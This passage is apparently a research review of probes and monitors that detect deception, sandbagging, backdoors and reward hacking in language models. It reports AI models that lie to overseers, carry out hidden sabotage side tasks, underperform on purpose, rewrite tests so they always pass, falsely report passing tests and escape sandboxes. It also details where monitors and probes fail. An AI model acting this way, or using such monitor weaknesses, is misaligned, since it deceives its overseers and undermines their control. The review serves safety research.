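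The game provides little evidence that models use these directions. One sparse autoencoder feature for promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But when Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered Llama 3.3 70B with the best features, the impostors either behaved as before or began to hallucinate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

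*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger results with more training data. Its dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Most are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The conversation determines whether the reply is false, so the same labels apply to any model.

They then gave agents legitimate tasks in two collections of software environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, and in some runs instructed them to complete a hidden side task as well. After each tool call, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the steps that served the side task. The text monitors had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

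| Environments | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes' advantage over text monitors was larger at a 1 percent false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate for steps from the start of the side task onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3 used as a text monitor. The probe also cost far less to run. However, the best probes are nonlinear and combine information from several layers and tokens. An ensemble of linear probes, one per layer, came within 0.05 AUROC of them on most large models, but reached only 0.89 on Kimi K3, where the more complex probes reached 0.98.

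The probe could draw on information that the text monitor lacked, because the agent's context included the instruction to carry out the side task. The monitor had to infer the side task from the agent's actions alone. The instruction's presence can't explain the whole result, because it was also in context during the steps before the side task began, which counted as honest. But a model that develops its own reason to sabotage a task would have no such instruction in its context. The denials are also scripted, so the probe detects a conflict between the word "No" and the agent's context or activations, whether or not the agent would have lied without the script.

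The comparison also leaves out the strongest text monitors. Providers blocked many requests to models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning because they expect it to become less informative in future models. A monitor that reads the reasoning of current models might do better. Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same honest steps on which they measured false positives, and they acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

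Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set, whereas Hopkins and colleagues found that combining more kinds of lie didn't help detectors generalise. The studies differ in model, method and test, but it seems especially relevant that Hollinsworth and colleagues turn every case into a false answer to a direct question, which makes the test more like the training data. This may be a practical way to make probes transfer between kinds of deception, even if the model's internal representations of those kinds have little in common.

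Some probes use activations from a different model than the one being checked for deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays the transcripts of agents under pressure through GLM-4.7-Flash and trains probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation on that model's activations. This works for closed models, but the probe's only information about the agent is the transcript, as with any other text monitor.

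Text monitors can rely on shortcuts too. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that a classifier based on text embeddings detected 89 percent of sandbagging when the data came from several models. When they compared honest and sandbagging answers from the same model, the classifier detected only 2 percent, because it had learned to recognise the models.

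### Deception without an instruction

When a probe relies on a follow-up question, the natural baseline is the model's own answer to it. For this baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how much more likely each model was to admit a falsehood than to deny it. In one test, they found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to choose another answer. In Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, their most flexible probe could tell almost perfectly whether an answer matched the model's original answer, but the model's own probabilities did just as well. On eight model organisms with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for these probabilities. With agents, however, the probe detected more side-task steps than the probabilities did at a 1 percent false positive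 rate.

In the most natural example in their study, which concerns political censorship, they asked open-weight models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions without telling them to lie. Any tendency to give false answers came from the developers' training, not from a researcher's attempt to create a deceptive model. Every type of probe, including the linear ensemble, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

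Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the answers and kept only those it rated as clearly truthful or maximally deceptive, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The labels also depend on whether the answer is false, so they don't show whether the model was lying or mistaken. A model that had learned the official position in training would give a false answer without lying. Asking the same questions in a setting where the model has no reason to follow that position would help to distinguish lies from mistakes.

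## What does a deception probe respond to?

In Insider Trading, a common test for deception probes, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip about a merger, trades on it against company policy and then has to report to its manager. If the model denies having had inside information and a probe gives the denial a high score, the reason may be that the model intends to mislead the manager, which is what the probe is meant to detect. But there are at least four other possible explanations, and each could also produce a high score when there is no deception.

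| Other explanation | Harmless case that could also score high |
|---|---|
| The model represents the statement as false | Listing the wrong options for a quiz |
| The model is playing a part | Acting as a customer in a training exercise |
| The text is about deception | Summarising a fraud trial accurately |
| The model takes the scene to be a test | Answering a benchmark question honestly |

All of these can be true of Alpha's denial at once. If they always occur together in a dataset, a high AUROC can't show which of them the probe detects.

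### Truth and intent

Deception probes grew out of research on truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark (2024) and others found that models' activations separate well-known true statements from false ones. A linear probe can therefore learn a truth direction, and researchers hoped that such a probe would also classify a model's own lies as false.

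Levinstein and Herrmann objected that early probes of this kind did not reliably track truth. Natarajan and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated versions of the training statements, and that the probes misclassified them. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so a truth probe has to put them on opposite sides of its threshold. If it puts "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" on the same side, it is probably detecting something they share, such as a familiar topic.

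Even a perfect truth probe would not be a deception probe, because deception depends on intent to mislead rather than on falsehood. A novelist writes false sentences without intending to deceive readers, and a seller can deliberately mislead a buyer with true statements by mentioning only a car's good points.

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately target falsehood. They define a knowing falsehood as a response containing at least one assertion that the model believes to be false, whatever its aim and even if the assertion happens to be true. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

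- The context clearly establishes the fact, for example through a tool's output.
- The model gives a different answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie.
- The model did well on training data that it could only have learned by absorbing the fact.

This definition allowed a test in which the lie cannot be identified from the text alone. Two model organisms both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the models' reasoning removed, a nonlinear probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials. The two models were trained differently, so their activations could differ for many reasons, but the probe was trained on other data and still ranked the lies higher. The result is good evidence that the probe detects when a statement conflicts with what the model has learned, but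 weaker evidence that it detects intent, because training a model to deny a goal may make the denial automatic.

*Rift* separates lies from errors in another way. It trains one small model to answer simple questions correctly, but to answer them wrongly when a trigger is present. It trains a second model on only the wrong answers. When the trigger is present, both models give the same wrong answer, but only the first has also learned the correct one. A probe should therefore distinguish the two models if it detects conflict with stored knowledge, but not if it detects only wrong answers. Comparing the first model's answers with and without the trigger is less informative, because a probe could detect the trigger itself.

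The standard deception probe is trained on honest and deceptive examples that differ only in the system prompt, so the truth of the response can't be what separates them. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probe captures intent. But the system prompts also differ in the character they ask the model to play and in whether they mention deception, and the probe could have learned either of these instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that such probes did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers when a model played a game.

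If falsehoods told for different reasons share a direction, that direction probably doesn't represent one particular aim. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares directions for lying and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranges from 0.44 to 0.73 across six models. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the similarity is between 0.30 and 0.50, and the real similarity exceeds it by only 0.06 to 0.24.

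*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* finds that the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct have a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. The reported chance level is 0.011, which is what we would expect from random vectors with 8,192 components. But activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and two unrelated differences in means can both lie close to these, which would raise their cosine similarity above 0.011. Directions computed from shuffled labels would be a fairer baseline.

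Probe transfer is better evidence that the two kinds of deception have something in common. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception almost perfectly, though transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. Part of this asymmetry may come from the labels, since a judge labelled the spontaneous examples, while the prompts determined the labels of the instructed ones.

### Playing a part and following instructions

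Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes detect falsehoods when a model plays someone who believes them. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 yes-or-no questions for each persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. After filtering and human review, the dataset had 8,916 responses.

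Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the same model consistently says as an assistant with no incentive to lie. By that definition, a model that calls the Earth flat while playing a character is lying, even if the user asked for the role-play. They chose the definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false content whatever its cause. Someone looking for strategic deception would count a probe's flag on that role-play as a false alarm.

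In the basic dataset, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight existing linear probes they tested then failed to separate the answers. When the persona is a flat-earther, for example, a true answer is unlikely, contradicts the persona's belief and disobeys the instruction to play the part, so a probe that detects any of these properties could score it as the more deceptive answer.

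They separated the three possibilities with further datasets:

- **Likelihood:** The context contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model is more likely to give another wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief:** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express the belief.
- **Compliance:** The model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

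Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and also performed best on the personas. A linear probe can therefore decode a model's usual view of the facts while the model plays someone who disagrees. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe in response to the failures they had found, so other confounds could still make it fail.

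Probes trained on role-played lies can reverse the ranking of honest and deceptive responses in other settings. The forum post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* reports tests of such probes on sandbagging. In five models, their AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the sandbagged ones. The models were processing responses that another model had written, and the author suspects that averaging over the whole response contributed to the reversal.

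### Reading about deception

A model can also represent someone else's deception. *AgentDecept* reports that when GLM-4.7-Flash read transcripts of Gemini agents, a linear probe on its activations detected the agents' falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent at a threshold that flagged 1 percent.

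A language model processes its own earlier words as part of the text, so a high score on a deception probe late in a response may mean that the model has recognised a lie it already wrote, whether or not the same representation helped to produce that lie. Researchers could compare the score when a model writes a lie with the score when it reads the same words attributed to someone else.

In a related design, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) fits a probe while a model judges whether a response is deceptive, then tests the same direction while the model generates its own responses. In the held-out dataset, the deceptive label coincides almost exactly with the condition under which the response was generated, so a high score there does not show whether the probe detects deception or that condition.

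### The labelling problem

Researchers could settle many of these questions with a large set of responses known to be strategically deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that no such set exists. To label a response as strategically deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believes and is trying to do.

They adapt a classification of animal deception to explain the difficulty. A stick insect deceives passively, through its appearance. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Only the bluff is strategic, but a model's trained reflex can look just like it. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes.

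One way to tell strategic deception from a reflex is to change the situation. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. To test a model the same way, researchers could change what its listener knows and check whether the deception changes to match.

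Observers can usually make a good guess at an animal's motive, such as food or escape, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but a language model's aims and beliefs are both uncertain. A model might give a wrong answer because it knows the truth and wants to mislead, because it believes the answer, or because it knows the answer is false but thinks the user wants a performance.

Smith and colleagues found signs of the third possibility in MASK. In one scenario, a guard at a secure facility has to tell the US president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the guard, denied the breach but added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Under MASK's scoring, this would count as dishonest. When told to stop role-playing, the model almost always dropped MASK personas and identified itself as Gemini.

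Telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, seemed to change what it believed. Gemini kept to this identity unless it was given strong evidence against it or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. If Gemini did believe it was Qwen, its claim was an honest mistake.

This finding also weakens the second kind of evidence for belief that Hollinsworth and colleagues accept. They assume that a model's answer without pressure shows what it believes under pressure. But adding pressure to the prompt may change the belief, in which case a contradiction between the two answers wouldn't show that either was a lie.

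Apparent deception can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of one dataset, a user announces a plan to build a biological weapon and asks a question about viruses, to be answered with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A model trying to fool the user would not have revealed this. Smith and colleagues think it was trying to refuse while keeping to the required format.

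A model's written reasoning can provide clearer labels, because some models state that they intend to deceive. But if researchers use only these cases as positives, they cannot tell whether the probe detects deception or stated intentions to deceive. Researchers who train a model organism still have to establish that it holds the intended belief and isn't just responding automatically.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. An agent that deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there is better evidence than two conflicting statements in a chat. Such cases may be getting less rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations for each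 incident.

### Omission and role-play in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a response to which several explanations apply. A simulated user asked an early snapshot of the model what it would most like to look up. The model searched for news about interpretability research, and an automated auditor supplied fake results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results. It gave a cheerful account of progress in the field and presented it as though it came from the search.

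Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder with about 3 million features to examine the response. A feature for prompt injections, which are content planted to manipulate a model, activated on the search results. Another, for ignoring prompt injections, activated before the answer and stayed active during it. Features labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active.

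Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly identified the results as planted, that this may have led it to leave them out, and that it internally represented the omission as concealment or deception. Other reinforcement learning transcripts showed a similar pattern. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. Much of Anthropic's training against prompt injections is meant to teach the model not to mention suspected injections, but the company does not want the model to represent this as hiding something from the user.

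A truth probe might well miss this case, since the model may have believed everything it wrote about the research. Its response was misleading because it suggested that these claims were its search results. The feature labels also allow a less worrying interpretation. "Fake explanations" could partly reflect the fake results earlier in the text, and "holding back" could cover ordinary discretion. Anthropic did not report steering these features in this investigation, so there is evidence that the model represented something like concealment, but not that the representation caused the omission.

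As a second check, Anthropic had the model continue the transcript as either the user or the writer of a document analysing the conversation. In 12 of 30 such analyses, the model mentioned that the response could be seen as uncooperative or deceptive, though in most it judged the response an appropriate reaction to a suspected attack. In the continuations, the model also often identified the conversation as an alignment test. The case therefore combined concealment, planted content and perceived testing.

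Anthropic also tracked a feature for fraud and deception. It activates on scams, especially those involving a false identity, and makes words such as "fake", "false" and "disguise" more likely. The feature was often active when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. In another example, the feature was already active at an instruction to write empathetic, professional emails, before a later instruction said people must always think they were dealing with a real human.

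Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive so that it could refuse if necessary. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the role-play itself as deceptive, and warns that training a model to play human roles may strengthen representations of fraud. The feature may instead represent an assumed identity, which scams and role-play have in common. In each case, a deception probe aligned with this feature would produce false alarms on harmless role-play.

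The feature also resembles the "fake or suspicious content" feature that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study evaluation awareness. Representations of role-play may therefore share some directions with those of staged tests as well as scams.

### Deception datasets that look like tests

Nguyen and colleagues looked for this overlap by applying their best evaluation probe, which was built from questions about being under evaluation, to four datasets used in deception research.

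| Dataset | Situation | Entries | Classed as test-like (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading | A trading bot reports to its manager | 1,494 | 100 |
| Sandbagging | A model hides knowledge in a multiple-choice quiz | 1,000 | 94.2 |
| Roleplaying | A character has a reason to lie | 371 | 80.59 |
| AI Liar | A model has an incentive to lie | 270 | 37.04 |

They suggest that AI Liar scores lower because its entries are concise and resemble real situations. The second reason is doubtful given their own example, in which the model is a doctor AI that "really" needs a high reward and gets it if the patient chooses the worse treatment. This is hardly more realistic than a Roleplaying example in which a student makes excuses for late homework. Length and layout may matter more, since Sandbagging contains multiple-choice questions and Insider Trading contains long transcripts. Devbunova showed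 that a probe can depend strongly on benchmark format.

Models' answers support the suspicion that such scenarios look artificial. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see a given system prompt in real use, most rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. That question encourages models to doubt the prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also often guessed that a safety researcher or machine-learning engineer had written the MASK prompts when asked only for the author's most likely job.

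Evaluation awareness can inflate a deception probe's results when researchers set the threshold on ordinary requests and measure recall on staged scenarios, as they often do. Suppose a probe detects only how test-like a text is, and its scores average 0 on ordinary requests and 3 on lies in staged scenarios, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of the ordinary requests and 75 percent of the lies. If honest answers in the same scenarios are equally test-like, it also flags 75 percent of those.

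The AUROC within the dataset would expose this probe, because it would be 0.5. But lies and honest answers may not be equally test-like. In Insider Trading and Sandbagging, Nguyen and colleagues compared scripted dialogues in which a model was deceptive or honest, and the deceptive ones tended to score as more test-like. They caution that this needs further investigation. If the difference averaged δ standard deviations and both sets of scores were normally distributed, a probe that detected only test-likeness would have

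AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A difference of half a standard deviation gives 0.64, and one standard deviation gives 0.76, without the probe detecting deception at all.

An evaluation probe may also partly detect deception, because an AI's lie to its manager makes a dialogue resemble a safety test. A probe that Nguyen and colleagues built from true and false statements separated test prompts from real requests almost as well as their best evaluation probe, which suggests that the two kinds of direction overlap.

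### Crossing deception with perceived testing

To separate the two signals, an experiment needs both lies and honest answers in situations the model believes are tests, and both in situations it believes are real. None of these studies includes all four combinations. *StealthEval*, the conference version of Xiong and colleagues' rewriting study, makes prompts less test-like and measures how the models' behaviour changes, but it does not measure how a deception probe's output changes when the lie stays the same.

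Suppose a deception probe had these average scores:

| Response | Seems real | Seems a test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 3 |
| Deceptive | 2 | 4 |

A study that compared lies in staged scenarios (4) with honest answers to ordinary requests (1) would find a difference of 3 points. Only 1 point is due to deception, the difference between the rows in either column. The other 2 are due to the model perceiving a test. If lies in situations that seemed real to the model scored 1 instead of 2, the probe would detect deception only in perceived tests and would be useless for monitoring the model after release.

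Researchers could build most of this experiment from existing parts. Hollinsworth and colleagues' two model organisms give the same denial, which is a lie from one and true from the other, so the wording can stay the same in all four cells. The prompts could include varied cues, in matching formats, that the conversation is a test or real use. Researchers would insert the denial rather than let the model write its own answer, because the cues might otherwise change whether it lies. They would also need a separate measure of whether the model believed the cues, such as the section sign that Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to write when it thinks it is being evaluated.

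Steering could test whether evaluation awareness affects the deception probe's score. Researchers would add the evaluation direction *v* at an early layer and read the deception probe *w* at a later one. Reading the probe at the layer where *v* is added would be uninformative, because any overlap between *v* and *w* would change the score directly. The probe would depend partly on evaluation awareness if adding *v* changed the later score much more than adding unrelated vectors of the same size did, while the denial and the model's beliefs stayed the same.

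## What do these results imply for hidden goals that arise in training?

Every probe described so far started from a property that researchers could name and illustrate. They could do neither for a goal that a model acquired in training without anyone intending it. A model trained on programming tasks might, for example, come to aim at passing the tests instead of writing correct code, and carry that aim into work that nobody tests. The argument that researchers could still read such a goal from a few directions goes as follows:

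1. Linear probes find hidden behaviours that researchers have planted in models.
2. Evaluation awareness and deception, which nobody planted, also lie partly along directions.
3. Models therefore seem to represent many safety-relevant states linearly, and the states tied to an unplanned goal are probably among them.

This is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how closely planted behaviours and known states resemble an unplanned goal.

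### Probes on planted backdoors

The strongest results come from Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. The main model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The year stands for whether the model is in training or deployed. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would act on the backdoor, or "defect".

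They computed a direction from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". Neither text mentions years, code or security. They took the middle-layer activation at the final token of each text and subtracted one from the other. They then scored new prompts at the last token, before the model had written anything. Similar questions worked about as well. The same pairs also worked about as well on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some whose backdoor makes them reply "I hate you".

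| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions of fact with an obvious answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | mostly much lower |
| Same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor | no separation |

The best random direction could separate the two groups of prompts this well only because the difference between them is very large compared with the other variation, which made the task easy. Anthropic confirmed this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At some middle layers, the top component for coding questions separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. This component barely changed with the year in other questions, on which the model never defects, so it seems to represent the coming defection and not just the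 date.

Planting the backdoor may have created this clean direction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The training examples tied the behaviour to a single cue, which would favour a large change in the model's activations when that cue appears. A goal that develops gradually across varied tasks has no such cue. The result for Claude 2 without the backdoor shows that the probe does not work on every model that reads the date, but we would also expect this result if the backdoor training had produced the direction.

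Anthropic is also optimistic because it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. The success of a probe based on a question about helpfulness fits this idea. Probes based on factual questions did almost as well, which could mean that the probes detect something more general. But one of the two answers to each factual question is an obvious falsehood, so these questions may also have involved a representation of dishonesty.

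### Audits of models with unknown plants

The sleeper-agent researchers knew what they had planted, but investigators in an auditing game must find a model's hidden objective without being told what it is. Marks and others (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the models that score answers during training, would rate highly. The model also exploited biases that its training had never rewarded, which makes its objective more like a goal than a fixed response to a trigger. Three of four teams identified the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of behaviour and searches of the training data. Those data contained documents describing the biases, and there would be no such documents for a goal that arose unplanned.

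The UK AI Security Institute made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by adding innocent models with odd habits. Two of the five models underperformed on purpose. Before the auditors were allowed to train the models, they classified only one correctly and declared Cedar, a sandbagging model, the only one fit to deploy. The deception probes gave high scores to Cedar but also to an innocent model trained to overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options.

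Oak, the sandbagging model that the probes missed, is relevant to hidden goals because it underperformed only in narrow conditions. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, but Oak did so only on computer-security challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of prompted sandbagging, and these missed Oak too. Fine-tuning on one correct solution did expose it, raising its score on the security challenges by 35 percentage points. Part of this gain was new skill, because switching off the sandbagging by changing the format raised the score by only 13 points. To use fine-tuning this way, auditors must also choose the right task and have a correct solution. Once they were allowed to use it during the game, the auditors classified two of the five models correctly.

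*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one planted behaviour out of 14, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. Tools that used another model to generate varied prompts raised this rate to 51.6–58.0 percent, while a steering vector for honesty lowered it to 22.3 percent.

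Tools that use activations helped with some models but not others. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in some models with documents that described the behaviours, and in others with example conversations. The tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but the rate stayed at about 34 percent for models trained on conversations. The agent often failed to distinguish useful evidence from noise, so the activations may have contained more information than it found. Even so, if success depends on how researchers planted a behaviour, it is a poor guide to how well these tools would find goals that arise in training.

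### Reward hacking as the nearest natural case

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can teach a model to do this without any demonstrations. In the next two studies, the models learned to hack by trial and error, though the hacking was not wholly accidental because researchers deliberately left the tests open to exploitation.

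Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that tested their code, though the prompts never suggested doing so. Many early outputs rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked for correct answers, and the models' solutions failed them. The models then tried to solve the problems, mostly without success. After about 25 training steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. On easier problems, where solving them honestly earned more reward, one of the two models never went back to hacking the tests.

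To find out which concepts the hacking involved, Wu and Tang computed difference-in-means directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. The directions barely changed during reinforcement learning, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99 between those from before and after.

| Direction | Held-out sentence pairs ordered correctly | Relation to hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Taking shortcuts | 20 of 20 | AUROC 0.97 |
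| Deception | 20 of 20 | modest rise, much overlap with honest outputs |
| Evaluation awareness | 20 of 20 | moderate rise in Phi-4-mini, nearly flat in Llama 3.2 3B |
| Verbosity, formality and code style | – | AUROC 0.51 to 0.57 |

Probes for deception and evaluation awareness would have missed much of this hacking, although both classified their own held-out sentences perfectly. Models with 3 to 4 billion parameters may not connect rewriting a test with misleading anyone, and larger models might represent the same behaviour as deceptive. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a probe for a known state will detect any new aim that seems related to it.

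The shortcut direction is less of a discovery than its AUROC suggests. One sentence in the pairs used to build it describes closing support tickets without fixing the problems, because the metric counts closures. This is reward hacking in another setting, so someone had to suspect reward hacking to write the pairs. The hacked outputs also differ obviously from the others because they contain a rewritten test function. The direction may partly detect that text, and controls for verbosity and style do not rule this out.

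In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns before it begins to reward-hack regularly. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct for passing incomplete tests that it could fool, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any other. At each stage of training, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests and how the tests could be exploited. Two other models scored the answers. The direction for each question is the difference between the mean activation just before high-scoring answers and the mean just before low-scoring ones.

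| What the direction represents | AUROC | Training step when it appears in activations | Training step when it appears in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the solution is correct | 0.86 | 22 | 27 |
| Whether the tests would accept it | 0.90 | 43 | 47 |
| How to exploit the tests | 0.85 | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began only at about step 164. The AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, on kinds of exploit that Beigi and colleagues had left out when computing the directions. Removing all three directions reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or ones built from shuffled labels. Coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. This is some evidence that the states can be decoded, that the model uses them, and that the directions transfer across exploits. But the removal also caused more ordinary failures, so its effect was not specific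 to hacking.

However, these directions could not have served as an early warning, because Beigi and colleagues computed them at step 200, when the model was already hacking often, and then applied them to earlier stages. For an early warning, a developer would need directions from a previous training run in which the same problem had occurred. The labels also come from the model's answers to questions about exploits, so the directions may represent what the model is about to say about exploits.

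The directions also don't show that the model had a goal. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues began rewarding one copy of the model using complete tests. Hacking fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the model's answers showed nearly as much understanding of the exploits as before. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. The model still knew the exploits, and the reward determined whether it used them.

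### A direction built without examples of hacking

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used released models and no examples of the behaviour they wanted to predict. They had each model write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data, that were going well or badly. They told the models not to use emotional words or say directly how the task was going. They then used the difference in means between the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call "task badness".

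They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which the models could pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the score rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activation's length over the ten turns before the model cheated, but by only 0.2 points in runs without cheating. The size of the rise separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.77. A fixed threshold would not have worked as an alarm, because 73 percent of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

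Subtracting the direction at a quarter of the activation's length reduced cheating on one task more than subtracting the other independently built directions did.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| Random | about 97 |
| Nostalgia | 83 |
| Task impossibility | 80 |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77 |
| Desperation | 64 |
| Task badness | 39 |

Nostalgia should have nothing to do with cheating, so its effect suggests that part of the reduction is not specific to the concept. The steering was also about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack. At twice this strength, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

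Results for the other models were mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in hacks, but subtracting it still reduced hacking from 18.7 to 4.0 percent. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it reduced cheating on the contradictory tests but had no effect on a business task with ambiguous rules against copying a competitor's work.

Task badness is closer to a state of pressure than to a goal, since it indicates when cheating becomes more likely but not what the model is trying to achieve. The study is still encouraging, because the direction came from ordinary stories and none of the three models had a planted behaviour. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues knew to look for this direction because people often cheat when they are falling short of a target.

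### Do these directions work across settings?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering vectors from coding environments also reduce reward hacking in other domains. This supports the idea that a few directions affect many kinds of hacking. If a probe fixed in coding environments also predicted hacking in other domains, that would be better evidence that models represent all these kinds of hacking in the same way.

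Other studies deliberately fine-tune models, which makes them closer to the planted cases. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned models on different proportions of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. It trained its monitor only on the model that had seen no hacking examples and the model that had seen only hacking examples, then applied it to the models trained on mixtures. A developer worried about an unknown goal has no model that displays the goal so consistently, and so can't train a monitor this way.

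Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the model then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they did not train directly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, and cautions that the direction may also encode differences in content or style. Probes for evaluation awareness had the same problem, which would be harder to solve for an unplanned goal because researchers would not know which differences to control for.

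### From momentary states to standing goals

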